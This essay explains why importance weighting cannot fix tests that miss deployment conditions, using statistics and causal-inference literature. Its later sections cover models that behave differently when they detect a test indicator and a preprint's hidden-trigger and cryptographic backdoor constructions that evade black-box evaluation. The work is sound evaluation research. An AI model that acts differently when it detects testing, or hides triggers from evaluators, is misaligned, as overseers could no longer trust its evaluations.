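# Positivity violations: why reweighting cannot correct tests that never cover deployment conditions

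## Importance weighting and the coverage it needs

In statistics, positivity is the requirement that every condition researchers want to draw a conclusion about had a positive (above-zero) probability of appearing in their data. It is also called overlap or common support. It matters whenever people test a system under one mix of conditions and then use it under another. Laboratories test cars on a fixed driving cycle before people drive them on real roads. Drug trials enrol some patients, and doctors later treat others. Developers test a language model on a prepared set of prompts and then release it to people who type whatever they like.

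When the mix of conditions in the tests differs from the mix in real use, analysts often use importance weighting, which counts some test results more heavily than others so that the weighted mix matches real use. The method is sound, but it cannot correct for a condition that never occurs in the tests, because there are no results to weight.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 requests, of which 80% are coding problems and 20% are requests for personal advice. The model fails on 1% of the coding problems and 4% of the advice requests, which comes to 80 failures of each kind and a raw failure rate of 1.6%. In real use, however, 30% of requests concern code and 70% ask for advice. The developer can correct for this without new tests by weighting each result by its kind's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. The weights are 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for coding and 0.70/0.20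 = 3.5 for advice, so the 80 coding failures count as 30 and the 80 advice failures as 280. The total is 310 failures in 10,000, or 3.1%, which is the rate users will encounter (30% of 1% plus 70% of 4%).

Raw test rates can also make performance look worse than it is. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) studied maps of nitrogen dioxide across Germany, where monitoring stations cover the country unevenly. Ordinary cross-validation, which predicts held-out measurements from the rest, overstated the maps' error. Weighting made the estimate better reflect the conditions in which people would use the maps.

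### The identity and the step that can fail

Write p(x) for the probability of input x in the tests and q(x) for its probability in real use. These are the test distribution and the deployment distribution, and the support of each is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Write f(x) for the probability that the system fails on input x. The quantity of interest is the average of f over deployment, E_q[f], and the derivation takes three lines:

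E_q[f] = Σ q(x) f(x)

= Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × f(x)

= E_p[f × q/p]

The last line is an average over the tests, so a tester can estimate it by multiplying each test result by its importance weight, q(x)/p(x), and taking the mean. For continuous inputs, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

The second line multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is above zero. If an input has q(x) above zero and p(x) equal to zero, its weight is undefined. Assigning it a large weight would not help, because the input never appears in the tests and there is no result to multiply. The weighted average then converges to the sum of q(x) f(x) over the covered inputs alone. It falls short of the true rate by the sum of q(x) f(x) over the uncovered inputs, which the tests do not measure.

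Tests must cover the inputs that occur in deployment, but they can also include others. An input that occurs only in tests gets a weight of zero, so testing it wastes some effort. A test suite can therefore be much broader than real use without harming the method.

### Unchanged behaviour

The derivation also assumes unchanged behaviour, meaning that the system fails on a given input as often in deployment as in the tests. This assumption is easy to overlook because it appears only in the notation, which uses the same f for both settings. It is separate from positivity, which concerns which inputs occur, and either assumption can hold without the other.

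In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will stop renewing. They estimated the model's F1-score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) on new data without using the new outcomes. In one scenario, the new data contained more people who seldom used the service. Importance weighting missed the true score by 0.01 on average, against 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. In another scenario, a simulated fault in the data pipeline set recorded activity to zero for a random half of the customers, which changed how customers with the same recorded activity behaved. Weighting then missed by 0.16, against 0.09 for no correction.

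The older data included customers with zero activity, so there were results to reweight. But those customers were inactive and likely to leave, whereas many of the new zeros belonged to active customers with faulty records, so the same recorded input no longer meant the same thing. The sizes of the errors come from one model and one dataset and don't generalise, but the mechanism does.

How finely the tester categorises inputs can determine which of the two assumptions fails. Suppose the tests contain only everyday requests for advice, while some people who ask for advice in deployment are in acute distress. If the tester labels all these requests "advice", positivity holds because tests and deployment both contain advice. The assumption of unchanged behaviour fails, however, because the failure rate on "advice" depends on the mix of requests. If the tester separates everyday requests from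 those made by people in distress, behaviour within each category may be stable, but positivity fails because the second category has a test probability of zero. The tests provide no evidence about requests from people in distress under either labelling, but a coverage check that uses the coarse label would miss this gap.

Medical statisticians face the same tradeoff. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) lists dropping a variable from the analysis as one possible response to poor overlap, but doing so introduces bias from whatever that variable was there to control.

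### One condition in three fields

Survey statisticians used this kind of reweighting earlier. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, describe the estimator now named after them, which estimates a population total when units have different chances of entering the sample. If unit i has the value y_i and enters the sample with probability π_i, the estimator sums y_i/π_i over the sampled units. Each unit contributes y_i/π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is y_i, and the estimate equals the population total on average. The multiplication and division are the same as before, with π_i in place of p(x). De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, state that the inclusion probabilities must be known and nonzero. A household without a telephone has π_i = 0 in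 a telephone survey, so it contributes nothing to the estimate, however many numbers the interviewers dial. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, give the usual interpretation of a weight as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents. The sampled households can represent a household without a telephone only by assumption.

De Waal and Scholtus contrast samples drawn by a designed procedure, where the chance of inclusion is known, with opt-in web surveys and similar collections, where it is usually unknown. Most prompt sets for language models look more like the opt-in survey, since nobody drew them from a list of everything that users will type.

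Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) state the requirement for causal inference in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*. They define the propensity score, e(x), as the probability that a person with characteristics x receives the treatment under study. They call treatment assignment strongly ignorable when two conditions hold at every x. The first is that people's potential responses are independent of which treatment they got. This is the assumption of unchanged behaviour: given x, treated and untreated people would on average respond alike to the same treatment. The second condition, positivity, is that e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

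Suppose an analyst wants to know how a whole population would fare under treatment but has outcomes only from the people who received it. Here p is the distribution of x among treated people, and q is its distribution in the whole population. By Bayes' rule, q(x)/p(x) equals the overall share of treated people divided by e(x), which is defined only if e(x) is above zero. Estimating how the population would fare without treatment, using outcomes from untreated people, requires e(x) to be below one, so the double inequality combines the positivity conditions for the two groups.

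Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied the ratio to fitting predictive models under covariate shift, where how often inputs occur changes but the outcome on each given input stays the same. When the form of the model is somewhat wrong, as it usually is, the best weight in large samples is the input's density in the population divided by its density in the observations. Shimodaira explicitly links this to sample surveys. The observed density is in the denominator, as π_i and e(x) were before, and must be above zero for the same reason.

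Brenning and Suesse use this ratio for testing. They first generate test tasks, whose support must cover that of deployment, and then weight the results by the ratio when averaging them. In their maps, predictions far from any monitoring station are harder, and ordinary cross-validation can contain too few of them. They therefore create such tasks by also hiding the stations within a varying distance of the place to predict. In their simulations, this procedure nearly removed the bias or reduced it substantially, provided that the test tasks covered the deployment tasks adequately.

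### Structural violations, near violations and chance misses

A structural violation occurs when a deployment condition has zero probability of appearing in the tests. A near violation occurs when the tests can include the condition but rarely do. A condition can also be missing by chance, even though it had a fair probability of appearing.

The medical literature mostly makes a single distinction between kinds of positivity violation. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates structural from random violations. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) separates structural violations from practical ones, where a treatment level is possible in theory but absent from the data. For a tester, it helps to distinguish rare conditions from missed ones, because rare conditions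 produce very large weights and missed conditions produce none.

If advice makes up only 0.1% of the 10,000 tests in the example, ten results have to represent 70% of real use. Each carries a weight of 0.70/0.001 = 700, while each of the 9,990 coding results carries about 0.3. Positivity and the identity still hold, so the weighted rate averages 3.1% over many repetitions of the whole exercise, but no likely single run gives an estimate close to that. At a failure rate of 4%, there is a 66% chance that none of the ten advice requests fails, which gives an estimate of about 0.3%. There is a 28% chance that exactly one fails, which adds 700/10,000, or seven percentage points, and raises the estimate to about 7.3%.

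Effective sample size measures the loss of precision from weighting. It is the number of equally weighted results that would be about as informative as the weighted sample, and it equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to about 4.9 million, nearly all of it from the ten advice results, so the effective sample size is 100 million divided by 4.9 million, or about 20. The formula is only a rough guide because it uses the weights alone and treats all results as equally variable, but it is close in this case. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 4.3 percentage points, and 20 requests drawn directly from real use would give 3.9. Survey statisticians often expect weighting to reduce precision slightly, as de Waal and Scholtus note, but here it removes nearly all of the sample's precision.

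Running more tests solves this problem. With a million tests, about 1,000 are requests for advice. Each still has a weight of 700, but no single one dominates, the effective sample size rises to about 2,040, and the standard error falls to 0.43 points. The effective sample size is close to the number of tests divided by the average squared weight, so it grows in proportion to the number of tests as long as that average is finite. The average is always finite when there are only a few kinds of input. With continuous inputs, the weights can grow without limit even though p(x) is never zero, which is presumably why Liu and colleagues use a stricter form of positivity that requires the propensity score to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

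If the tests contain no advice at all, every coding result has weight 0.3, and the weighted failure rate converges to 0.3% as the developer adds more tests. If the developer rescales the weights to average 1, as is common, the rate converges to 1%, the failure rate for coding. Both figures are wrong, even though their standard errors become tiny with enough tests. A cleverer formula would not help, because two models that differ only in how they handle advice would produce identical test results.

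| Advice as a share of tests | Advice results in 10,000 tests | Weight on each | Effective sample size | The same with 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 3.5 | about 3,900 | about 390,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | about 204 | about 20,400 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 700 | about 20 | about 2,040 |
| 0% | 0 | none exists | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the bottom row, the tests contain no advice, so all the remaining weights are equal and the effective sample size looks perfect. Effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread over the results that exist, so a high value is not evidence of coverage. The average weight is more useful for detecting missing coverage, because the weights average 1 in expectation when p and q are known and positivity holds. Here they average 0.3, the covered share of deployment, and the missing 0.7 is the uncovered share, u. Rescaling the weights to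 average 1 hides this shortfall.

Chance misses are harder to classify because the results can look the same as under a structural violation. If each test has a 0.01% chance of being an advice request, 10,000 independent tests will contain none with a probability of 37%. From 10,000 such tests without one advice request, the developer can infer with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.03%. A larger sample lowers that upper bound but never brings it to zero, so the developer needs to know how the tests were put together to tell the two cases apart. Rosenbaum and Rubin described a related problem in finite samples. Unless x takes only a few values, most values in a sample belong only to treated people or only to untreated people, so an analyst has to model the propensity score.

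Ring and Schomaker argue that true structural violations are extremely rare. If the scientific question makes sense, the treatment must be possible in principle, and even where a drug is illegal or medically ruled out for some patients, a few will take it anyway. On this view, most textbook cases are very severe near violations. That seems right for clinical data, because patients and doctors do break rules. I would not expect it to carry over to tests that people design, because a prompt set can leave out a language or a topic entirely, without even a few exceptions.

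Even where the argument holds, it may help little in practice, because a small enough probability is as hard to overcome as a probability of zero. In the running example, the developer needs about 490,000 tests to reach an effective sample size of 1,000 if advice makes up one test in a thousand, and about 490 million if it makes up one in a million.

### How analysts look for poor overlap

The standard check is to estimate the propensity score for everyone in the study and plot its distribution separately for each treatment group. Liu and colleagues recommend this check but note that positivity cannot be tested directly, so the plots must be combined with knowledge of the field. A similar check for test suites is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs, then look for regions where its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It is important to determine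 whether a violation is random or structural. Some methods discard or cap extreme weights so that the resulting bias vanishes as the sample grows, but Liu and colleagues warn that these methods work for random violations and fail for structural ones.

With two treatments and a few categories of patient, empty cells in a cross-tabulation are enough to show a positivity violation. Continuous quantities are harder to check, since any finite sample leaves almost every exact value unobserved. Ring and Schomaker review the existing tools and find limitations in each. A simulation method that estimates the bias directly is tied to one estimator and also reacts to other kinds of sparse data. Estimating the full density of the treatment produces a high-dimensional object that is hard to interpret. Regression trees that search for sparse subgroups have so far dealt with binary treatments, and the user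 has to choose the threshold for when a subgroup is too sparse.

Their own diagnostic measures how much data lies near each point where the analysis needs a prediction. The analyst has to decide what counts as near and how much data is enough, and neither has a neutral answer. The check is attractive because analysts can run it before choosing an estimator, and it applies to the exact question at hand.

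Bao and Schomaker summarise coverage at each treatment value with one number, the non-overlap ratio. For each kind of patient, they find the range of most likely treatment values that together hold a set share of the probability, such as 95%. The non-overlap ratio of a value is the share of the population whose range excludes it. They apply it to CHAPAS-3, a trial among children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda, to study how the chance of treatment failure depends on the concentration of the drug efavirenz in the blood. Children who clear the drug slowly may be unable to reach very low concentrations, and those who clear it quickly rarely reach very high ones. The data support concentrations between roughly 1 and 3.5 mg/L well but are sparse on either side, so estimates at the extremes rely on extrapolation.

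The 95% figure is a convention, though, and it means that about 5% of the probability for every kind of patient counts as poorly supported, even where the data are plentiful. Bao and Schomaker acknowledge that the distinction has no meaning if all values are equally likely. The ratio can be used to rank values by how unusual they are, but not to establish that a probability is zero.

None of these tools separates structural violations from severe sparsity. Ring and Schomaker see no need to, since the two cause the same problems in a dataset that is already complete. But a tester with budget for more tests has to tell them apart to decide whether to run more of the same tests or build different ones, and can only do so from the design of the tests.

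Checks on one feature at a time can also miss a gap. The method of Brenning and Suesse chooses weights so that each recorded feature has the right overall distribution. If 70% of deployment requests ask for advice and the tests contain none, no weights can produce that share, so the gap is obvious. But suppose 70% of deployment requests ask for advice, 20% are in Norwegian, and the tests include English advice, English coding and Norwegian coding. Weights of 70%, 10% and 20% reproduce both totals, even though no test covers advice in Norwegian. Recording combinations of features would expose this gap, but the tests would then have to cover many more categories.

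None of these checks can detect a feature that the tester did not record, but the system under test may still respond to it.

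## Two systems that give the same test results

Suppose the software that runs the developer's 10,000 tests puts a formatting line at the top of every request, and no user ever types that line. The line is a test indicator, which is a feature that the system under test can detect and that takes one value in tests and another in deployment. Let t be 1 when the line is present and 0 when it is absent, so t is 1 in every test and always 0 in deployment.

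System A is the model from the opening example. It fails on 1% of coding problems and 4% of requests for advice, whether or not the line is there. System B has the same failure rates as A when the line is there, but without it B fails on 30% of both kinds of request. In the tests, both systems have a raw failure rate of 1.6%, which becomes 3.1% when the developer weights the results by task. Users of A will encounter that 3.1% rate, while users of B will encounter a rate of 30%.

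B need not be deceptive. Its developers may have trained it only on requests that contained the line, so it performs badly on others. The argument below depends only on how the two systems behave, so it applies to accidents as well as deliberate cheating.

### Why no analysis of the results can separate them

Let S be the support of the test distribution p. Each test draws an input x from p and records whether the system failed. The probability of a set of results is a product with one factor per test, which is p(x) × f(x) for a failure and p(x) × (1 − f(x)) for a success. An input outside S has p(x) = 0, so any set of results that contains it has probability zero. The distribution of the test data therefore stays the same however f changes outside S.

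The deployment failure rate would change, because it is the sum of q(x) f(x) over all inputs, including the uncovered ones. Those inputs make up a share u of deployment, so changing f from 0 to 1 on all of them raises the rate by u. In the example, u is 1 because every deployment request has t = 0 and no test does. A and B are two of the many systems that share one distribution of test data.

An estimator is a rule for turning test data into a number. Since the data have the same distribution under A and B, so does the output of any estimator, even one that uses exact knowledge of p and q. It therefore cannot converge to 3.1% for A and 30% for B. Statisticians call the deployment rate "not identified", meaning that the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together do not determine it, however large the sample.

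Every possible set of test results is as probable under A as under B, so Bayesian updating on the results does not change the relative odds of the two systems. Someone who thought A four times as likely as B before the tests should still think so afterwards. Other evidence, such as how the developers trained the system, could change those odds.

The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent draws either. A developer can choose each test based on earlier results, and as long as every test is in S, the sequence of tests and results has the same distribution for both systems.

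At the level of exact text, tests leave nearly all of deployment uncovered for every language model, because hardly any long request that users type appears word for word in a test set. Test results alone therefore can't support conclusions about deployment. People draw those conclusions by also assuming that behaviour depends on coarser features than the exact text, for instance that a system which can sort one list of names can sort another. For most differences between tests and real use, this kind of assumption is reasonable, and nobody bothers to state it. It is harder to justify for a test indicator, because the indicator separates tests from real use completely and the system can detect it. The developer then needs some reason beyond the test results to believe that the system's behaviour doesn't depend on the indicator.

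### Leaving the indicator out, or putting it in

The developer has to decide what counts as an input. If x is the task alone, tests and deployment overlap, but B then fails on 4% of "advice" in tests and 30% in deployment. The assumption of unchanged behaviour is therefore false, and the weighted estimate is wrong by 26.9 percentage points.

If x includes both the task and t, the assumption of unchanged behaviour holds again. B's behaviour is a fixed function of x, which gives 4% for advice with the line and 30% for advice without it in any setting. But positivity now fails, because the tests never include a request without the line. The developer can choose variables that satisfy positivity or variables that keep behaviour unchanged, but no choice does both.

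The requests from people in acute distress posed a similar dilemma, but there the developer could write new tests that included distressed users. A developer can also remove a test indicator from new tests if it is just a formatting line. But if the system responds to the fact that nobody will act on its answer, the developer can remove that indicator only by letting somebody act on the answer, which would make the test real use.

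Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, argue for leaving some features out of the weighting. In their example, one feature overlaps between the labelled data and the target data, while a second lies between 0 and 1 in the labelled data and between −1 and 0 in the target data. Weighting on both features makes every weight zero, and so the estimate is zero too. But they stipulate that the second feature is irrelevant to the model's performance, so weighting on the first alone gives the right answer.

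System A fits that example. System B also appears to, judging by the test data, but dropping the feature gives an answer for B that is far too low.

Chen and colleagues allow an analyst to drop a feature if, given the other features, it is independent of the model's errors. They state this condition separately for the labelled distribution and the target distribution. B satisfies the condition as literally stated, because t is constant within each distribution and a constant is independent of everything. But the analyst needs the error rate at t = 0 to equal the error rate at t = 1, and checking this requires results at both values.

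Dropping features is still often sensible. In experiments on text and images, the method of Chen and colleagues cut estimation error by up to a factor of three compared with standard importance weighting when the chosen features fully captured how the data had shifted. They could measure the improvement because they also had the correct answers for the target data. A developer doesn't have those answers before release, and has to judge which features matter.

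### What weighted estimators return

Suppose the developer takes the cautious route, includes every feature and knows the true weights. The developer can then average the weighted results in two standard ways, both used in the earlier example where the tests contained no requests for advice. The unnormalised estimator, which divides the weighted failures by the number of tests, gave 0.3%. The self-normalised estimator, which divides them by the sum of the weights, gave 1%.

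In general, if r is the failure rate on the covered part of deployment, the unnormalised estimator converges to (1 − u)r and the self-normalised one converges to r.

With a perfect test indicator, no test input ever occurs in deployment, so every weight is zero. The unnormalised estimator gives a failure rate of 0 for both systems, and the self-normalised one gives 0/0. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that when the weights sum to zero, the problem is obvious without a diagnostic. The unnormalised 0 is more dangerous than 0/0 because it looks like an excellent result.

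Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study systems such as movie recommenders, whose owners want to judge a new policy from records of an old one. The old policy may never have recommended some of the items that the new policy would recommend. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the unnormalised estimator then leaves out exactly the average reward from recommending those items, in effect giving each a reward of zero.

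Zero can be a harsh or a generous guess, depending on the reward scale. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted all rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0. The shift didn't change which recommendation was best, but it made zero the highest possible reward, and policies trained with the estimator became much worse. More data would not have prevented this. Suppose a good policy has an average reward of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7. If the bad policy makes at least 60% of its choices where there are no records, the procedure may select it even with infinite data.

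The same thing happens in failure testing. If the developer counts failures, the unnormalised estimator treats every uncovered request as a success and returns (1 − u)r. If the developer counts successes and subtracts the result from 1, it treats every uncovered request as a failure and returns (1 − u)r + u. The two estimates use the same data and method but differ by u, the uncovered share.

More elaborate estimators predict the outcomes of uncovered cases. Doubly robust estimators, for example, combine weighting with a regression model of the outcomes, and Sachdeva and colleagues show that they rely on the regression alone for uncovered cases. The remaining bias is the average error of those predictions, counted over the uncovered share. In the running example, t equals 1 in every row of the data, so the regression cannot estimate any effect of t. Most software drops a constant column like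 that, and the regression then predicts 3.1% for both A and B. In the experiments of Sachdeva and colleagues, doubly robust estimation worked well when the regression was good, but its advantage shrank substantially when the regression had fewer input features.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extends weighting to problems where the target contains conditions that the original data lack. The method splits the target into a covered and an uncovered part, then uses weighting for the covered part and averages results directly over the uncovered part. It therefore needs validation data from the uncovered part, which the original data cannot provide.

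### When the average weight gives a warning

The average of the true weights still offers some protection, as it did when the tests contained no advice. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its expected value is always 1 − u, and in their experiments it approached that value as the sample grew. For a perfect test indicator, the average weight is 0, which is a clear warning.

The developer gets this warning only if they know how often each input, including its value of t, occurs in deployment. Before release, there may be no deployment inputs to examine. A developer who has only a forecast of the mix of tasks can compute weights by task, but those average exactly 1 (80% of tests at 0.375 and 20% at 3.5), so the developer sees no sign of a problem.

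Even when the developer has a sample of deployment inputs, the usual ways of estimating weights can hide the gap. One common method is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs and convert its probabilities into weights. If t is among the features, the classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly and gives every test input a tiny probability of having come from deployment. The resulting weights average well below 1, which would reveal the gap. But because the probabilities are rarely exactly zero, analysts can rescale the weights to average 1, as they usually do, and this removes the evidence. The developer can still detect the problem from the classifier's near-perfect accuracy.

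The algorithm of Chen and colleagues also forces the average weight to 1. It represents the target distribution as a reweighted version of the labelled data, and probabilities must sum to 1, so all of the estimated target falls on inputs that the labelled data contain. Chen and colleagues can do this because they assume that the labelled and target data overlap in the features used for weighting. The average weight is therefore not evidence of overlap, since the algorithm sets it to 1 whether or not the assumption holds.

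### Worst-case bounds

Although the deployment rate is not identified, the tests can still narrow it down. Let s be the unknown failure rate on uncovered conditions. The overall rate is

(1 − u)r + us

and s lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Setting s to each extreme gives the bounds

[(1 − u)r, (1 − u)r + u].

The interval has width u. No one can narrow it without further assumptions, because for every value inside it, some possible system has exactly that deployment rate and produces the same test data.

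Suppose 5% of real requests are in languages that the tests leave out, and the failure rate on the rest is 3.1%. The covered requests contribute 0.95 × 3.1%, or about 2.9%, to the overall failure rate, so its bounds are about 2.9% and 7.9%. A developer who can tolerate a failure rate of 10% can release the system without knowing anything about the missing languages, provided the other assumptions hold. But these tests cannot show that the rate is below 5%, because even a system that passed all of them could fail every request in the missing languages. To certify from test results alone that the failure rate is below some limit, the developer first has to bring the uncovered share below that limit.

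Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, trace worst-case bounds for treatment effects to independent work by Manski in 1990 and Robins in 1989. Those early bounds did not assume overlap or that the analyst had measured every common cause of treatment and outcome, so they were too wide to ever rule out a treatment effect of zero. Susmann and colleagues assume that every common cause has been measured, but do not assume overlap. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the width of their bounds is the share of people with no chance of treatment plus the share with no chance of going untreated. When those shares are small compared with the effect among everyone else, the bounds can exclude zero.

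Analysts more often respond to poor overlap by reporting the effect only for people who could have received either treatment. The equivalent in testing is to report r and state which conditions it covers. This report is accurate, but it leaves out the conditions that the system's users may care about most.

Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst move people with a very small chance of one treatment into the uncovered group. The same step helps with near violations in testing. Suppose one kind of request makes up 2% of deployment but only one of the 10,000 tests. That test result has a weight of 200, so it adds two percentage points to the estimate if the system fails and nothing if it succeeds. The weighted estimate therefore falls at the top or bottom of the worst-case interval, depending on that one result. Discarding the result and reporting the interval loses little information and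 describes the evidence better.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) turns this idea into a practical method. It sets any weight above a chosen limit to zero, estimates the share of deployment lost as 1 minus the average weight after this step, and adds worst-case bounds for that share. It then reports uncertainty from missing coverage separately from uncertainty due to limited sample size, so the analyst can see which is larger and collect different data if it is the first or more of the same data if it is the second.

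In a test on the Bing search engine, engineers multiplied the thresholds that decide which ads appear prominently by a random factor and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. The factor was between 0.52 and 1.74 for 95% of page views. They used these records to estimate what would have happened under other thresholds. They also lowered the thresholds by about 18% on separate traffic, and the measurements there closely matched the estimates. For thresholds outside the range covered by the random factors, the interval that accounts for missing coverage widened sharply.

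Those engineers had drawn the random factors themselves, so they knew the true weights. The developer of a language model seldom knows them, so u is uncertain. An upper limit on u still gives valid bounds, because the interval only widens as u grows. The harder problem is that a figure such as 5% is valid only if no test indicator affects the system's behavior. If the system may respond to the formatting line, u is 100%, and the bounds run from 0 to 100%.

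| What the developer does with the test results | Answer for A | Answer for B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights by task only | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Weights by task and line, unnormalised, counting failures | 0% | 0% |
| Weights by task and line, unnormalised, counting successes | 100% | 100% |
| Weights by task and line, self-normalised | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| Fills the gap with a regression | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Computes worst-case bounds | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
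| True failure rate in deployment | 3.1% | 30% |

Analysts can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on how quickly outcomes change between covered and uncovered conditions, as *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) does. The extra precision comes from the assumption.

### Srivastava's bound for randomly drawn tests

A perfect indicator is an extreme case. In practice, a software fault might leave the formatting line out of a few tests, and a tester would want to know how much those few help. The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a formula that covers both perfect and imperfect indicators.

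Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one. The two give identical outputs except on a set of trigger inputs, where the unsafe model behaves differently. The formula has four symbols:

- ε (epsilon) is the probability that a test input is a trigger, or an upper limit on it.
- δ (delta) is the probability that a deployment input is a trigger, or a lower limit on it.
- L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs, where loss runs from 0 to 1. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, L is a difference in failure rates.
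- m is the number of tests, which the evaluator draws independently from the test distribution.

The theorem states that, whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the deployment risk, the average absolute error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

A single test can reveal a difference between the models only if it hits a trigger, which happens with probability at most ε, so all m tests miss with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. When they all miss, the evaluator's data look the same under both models. The models' deployment risks differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is off by at least δL/2. Srivastava shows that, if each model is equally likely to be the real one, the estimate falls on the wrong side with probability at least half of (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying this probability by δL/2 proves the bound.

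Suppose the formatting line is missing from one test in 10,000, so ε = 0.0001, and the developer runs m = 1,000 tests. The chance that every test includes the line is (1 − ε)^m, or about 90.5%, and the bound is about 0.226 × δL. For systems A and B, δ is 1 because no deployment request has the line, and L is 26.9 percentage points, the difference between 30% and 3.1%. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 6.1 points on average for one of the two systems.

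More tests do help here. By Srivastava's detection formula, about 30,000 tests give a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. One trigger may not be enough to distinguish the systems, since B correctly handles 70% of requests without the line and A occasionally fails too. But more triggers will appear as testing continues, and the developer will eventually see the difference.

At ε = 0, the factor (1 − ε)^m equals 1 for every m, so the bound is δL/4 however many tests the developer runs. The smallest possible worst-case error is in fact twice that, δL/2. For any estimate, the distances to the safe model's risk and the unsafe model's risk add up to at least the gap between those risks, which is δL. Because the test data are the same for both models, the two average errors also add up to at least δL, so the larger is at least δL/2. Reporting the midpoint achieves exactly δL/2. For A and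 B, the best the developer can do is report 16.55%, which is wrong by 13.45 points whichever system it is.

Srivastava's figure is lower because the proof counts errors only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. An estimate on the correct side can also be wrong, and including those errors gives (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m for any ε. The worst-case interval gives the same result. If the failure rate on uncovered conditions could be anything from 0 to 1, the best single guess is the middle of the interval, with a worst-case error of u/2, or 50 points when u is 100%.

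### Which of the assumptions matter

Srivastava assumes that the safe and unsafe models' outputs never overlap on trigger inputs, so a single trigger would reveal which model the evaluator has. A and B don't satisfy this assumption, because both sometimes succeed and sometimes fail without the line. The lower bound still applies, since its proof uses only the fact that any two output distributions differ by at most 1. If the outputs on triggers are harder to tell apart, the evaluator's task becomes harder.

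A later proposition in the preprint is meant to relax this assumption, but one of its inequalities is reversed. It assumes that the outputs on triggers differ by at least some amount c, whereas the proof requires them to differ by at most c. The error doesn't matter for randomly drawn tests, because the original bound still holds.

The result does depend on the assumption that the models behave identically on all other inputs. If B differed even slightly from A when the line was present, perhaps by giving shorter answers, an evaluator could tell the two systems apart with enough tests. The evaluator would also need to know that shorter answers in tests go with failures in deployment. Real systems may well leak information this way, so the bound describes the worst case. Srivastava acknowledges this and does not claim that models trained in the ordinary way have hidden triggers.

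### When the evaluator chooses the queries

So far the evaluator has drawn tests at random. Srivastava also considers an evaluator who can send the model any input, and can choose each one after seeing the earlier responses. The bound for this case is

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same ε of 0.0001 and 1,000 queries, it is about 0.0000225 × L. For δ = 1, that is about 10,000 times smaller than the bound for randomly drawn tests, and at ε = 0 it is zero.

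An evaluator who can choose any query can leave out the formatting line. B would then fail about 30% of the time, so a few dozen queries would expose it. To keep such an evaluator from finding the triggers, they have to be unpredictable. Srivastava therefore scatters them over all possible inputs with a random hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number. An input is a trigger if its number falls below ε. Every query then has a probability ε of hitting a trigger, however the evaluator chooses it, and m queries find one with a probability of at most mε.

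But users can't predict the triggers either. On average over the random choice of hash function, triggers make up a share ε of any input distribution, including the one in deployment. The unsafe model's risk is then on average only εL higher than the safe model's, so an evaluator who never finds a trigger still makes only a small error. Srivastava acknowledges this and notes that the construction cannot make triggers common in deployment while keeping them rare among the evaluator's queries.

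The theorem also assumes, though Srivastava doesn't say so, that deployment is spread over far more inputs than the evaluator can query. If users only ever sent the same 500 requests, an evaluator who knew them and had a budget of 1,000 queries could try all 500 and find every trigger among them.

Choosing queries freely helps only if the evaluator can produce the deployment value of the indicator. That is easy when the indicator is a formatting line, at least once somebody suspects it. If the system responds to something the evaluator cannot reproduce, every query stays inside the support of the tests. The proof about A and B then still applies, and the bound of δL/2 holds whether the evaluator chooses the queries or draws them at random.

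### Triggers that only deployment can produce

Srivastava's third result uses cryptography to cover the case where the evaluator can choose queries freely and triggers are common in deployment. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if applying the function to π gives x. The deployment environment has the key, so it can compute a matching π for any x and attach it. Every deployment input is then a trigger, and δ = 1. An evaluator who lacks the key and picks both parts at random has a 1 in 2^n chance of hitting a trigger with each query, where n is the length of each part in bits. For n = 128, no realistic number of such queries would be enough to find one.

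Srivastava stresses that the evaluator must also be unable to compute the function in the easy direction. Otherwise it could pick any π, compute the matching x and send the pair. The model therefore has to check for triggers internally without exposing the function.

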